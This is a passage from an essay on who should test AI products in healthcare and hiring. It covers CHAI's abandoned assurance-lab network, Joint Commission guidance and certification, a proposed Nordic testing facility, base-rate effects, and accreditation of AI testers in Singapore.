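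In October 2025 two senior health officials attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* and ruled out making taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. But the plan had already failed by then, so the new administration's hostility cannot be the main explanation for its failure. Smaller projects continue. For example, the American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are preparing to validate predictive AI for heart disease.

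### When the builder tests at the customer's site

After giving up the network, CHAI worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, on voluntary guidance for hospitals that use AI. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, advises hospitals to make sure that someone has tuned or tested their tools on local data. It also advises hospitals to ask the seller, before buying a tool, how it tested the product and looked for bias, and whether it is willing to validate the product on a sample that represents the place where staff will use it.

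The guidance also lets the hospital's own staff, an outside company or the seller do the later monitoring, and the contract should settle who does it. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. The guidance sets no sample sizes or error limits, so a hospital could follow it with a very small test.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that it covers a hospital's policies, monitoring and training but does not certify any AI product. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a tool that works badly.

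Testing by the seller at the hospital is probably the cheapest way to combine technical skill with local data, but the seller wants to keep the customer. *Misaligned by design* (Stummer, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Swedish evaluation of an AI tool that writes notes from medical consultations. Staff reported that their time per note fell from 6.69 to 4.72 minutes. The seller helped report the study, which had no comparison group. The analysis of editing left out 138,196 of the 236,153 notes because the system had recorded no editing time for them. Clinicians might have used those notes unchanged, edited them elsewhere or thrown them away.

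A hospital should want someone other than the seller to find out what happened to the missing notes, although the seller's involvement does not make the figures wrong. The employer in the hiring example could protect itself fairly easily by choosing the old applications, setting the pass mark in advance, and keeping its recruiters' judgements from the CV-software company until the product had ranked everyone.

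### A regulator's test facility

Stummer and colleagues propose a more independent system for testing AI in Nordic primary care. They would share the work among medicines regulators, existing medical device assessment bodies and networks of research practices, rather than create a new agency. Several regional centres would do the testing, to keep it close to the languages and patients involved.

Builders would pay fees into a common pool when they entered the market and whenever they updated a model, and the system would assign each builder an assessor. Taxpayers would fund monitoring after launch, because sellers have no incentive to pay for it. The assessors would publish all results, including failures, and repeat the assessment after every substantive change to a model.

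The proposal also has a strict fairness rule. Before testing, assessors would declare the largest acceptable gap between groups. They would then report results separately by factors such as language, age and migration background. A product that widened an existing gap in care would fail for that reason alone.

The main practical weakness is delay. A builder that changed its model several times a year would need several assessments, and each delay would keep both improvements and faults from patients. A facility would probably need a short standard test for minor updates and a full one for larger ones. Practices would still have to try the product with their own staff, which is why Stummer and colleagues want tests in real workflows.

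### Does a laboratory's result carry over?

A more basic problem with CHAI's plan than its politics was that a hospital cannot assume a laboratory's result will hold for its own patients, any more than it can a developer's. John Halamka and Paul Cerrato supported the network, but in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* they accepted that approved algorithms would probably fall short if the network ignored local needs and workflow.

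How much of a laboratory's testing a hospital has to repeat depends on what differs between the two settings. Suppose a laboratory finds that a diagnostic tool detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 200 of the laboratory's 1,000 patients are sick, the tool flags 240 people, of whom 160 (67%) are sick. In a general practice where only 20 of 1,000 patients are sick, the same tool flags 114 people, of whom 16 (14%) are sick.

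The practice could work this out without testing the tool, using only the laboratory's two error rates and the local rate of disease. But this works only if the error rates stay the same, and they often do not. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in medical AI to differences between the patients in the test and those in real use. The practice would have to check a sample of its own patients to find out whether the rates hold for them. It would also have to measure how many of the tool's errors its own doctors catch.

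The objection holds for approval, because a laboratory cannot certify that a product will work everywhere. It is weaker against more modest jobs, such as detecting changes. A laboratory for recruiters could run the CV product on the same 2,000 reference CVs every month and warn all its customers when an update changed the rankings. It would miss changes that affected only kinds of CV not in its collection, but most employers would have no other way to notice an unannounced update.

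### What deployers can share

Singapore's government publishes one set of shared test methods in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks and discusses how much testing is enough. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

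Radiologists share tools while keeping the data local. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes software from the American College of Radiology that lets hospitals evaluate models on their own images, and a second service that monitors how algorithms perform in use. For deployers that have records but no programmers, this arrangement seems more promising than a central laboratory.

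A shared method may still need local changes. A standard score for summaries might weight every fact equally, but the Singapore pilot's organisers point out that a wrong polyp count can make a colonoscopy summary useless. Someone who knows the work has to decide which errors are that serious. Deployers also cannot share the cases that represent their own applicants or patients, the staff who review the output, or the routine those staff follow when using it.

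### Who checks the testers?

A deployer that cannot test a product may also be unable to judge whether a tester is any good. In the Singapore report, the co-founder of one testing firm writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. By the formula given earlier for failure-free tests, it takes about 92,100. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%, so a customer that relied on the co-founder's figure would be far too confident in a clean result.

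The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the pilot's participants wanted accreditation for testers and common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation scheme, planned for the third quarter of that year. According to the Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the scheme will assess a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation will be free and last 12 months. It will not cover differences between deployments or changes made after a test, and the deployer will remain responsible for accepting the risk.

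The listed criteria do not include independence, although an executive at one interested firm said accreditation would help the firm prove it was independent. A competent firm can still depend on the developer for its next contract. In BeeKeeperAI's arrangement, for example, the developer paid for the test, and Mount Sinai, which supplied some of the data, was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. Disclosing such conflicts, as CHAI's certification required companies to do, does not remove them.

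The accreditor needs to be independent too. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that some startups shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. In February 2026 CHAI told its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified, four months after one of them signed its certification agreement. A hospital that chose a supplier partly because of the certificate would have had to reconsider that choice.

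Pooling fees and assigning assessors, as Stummer and colleagues suggest, would make assessors more independent than disclosure would. Publishing results also matters, because a builder that can suppress bad ones can keep paying for tests until it gets a good one. An accreditor could check competence by giving every firm that seeks accreditation the same practice application with known faults planted in it, such as a prompt that penalises career breaks. Firms that missed the faults would fail, and the accreditor would also learn how closely different testers agree about the same product.
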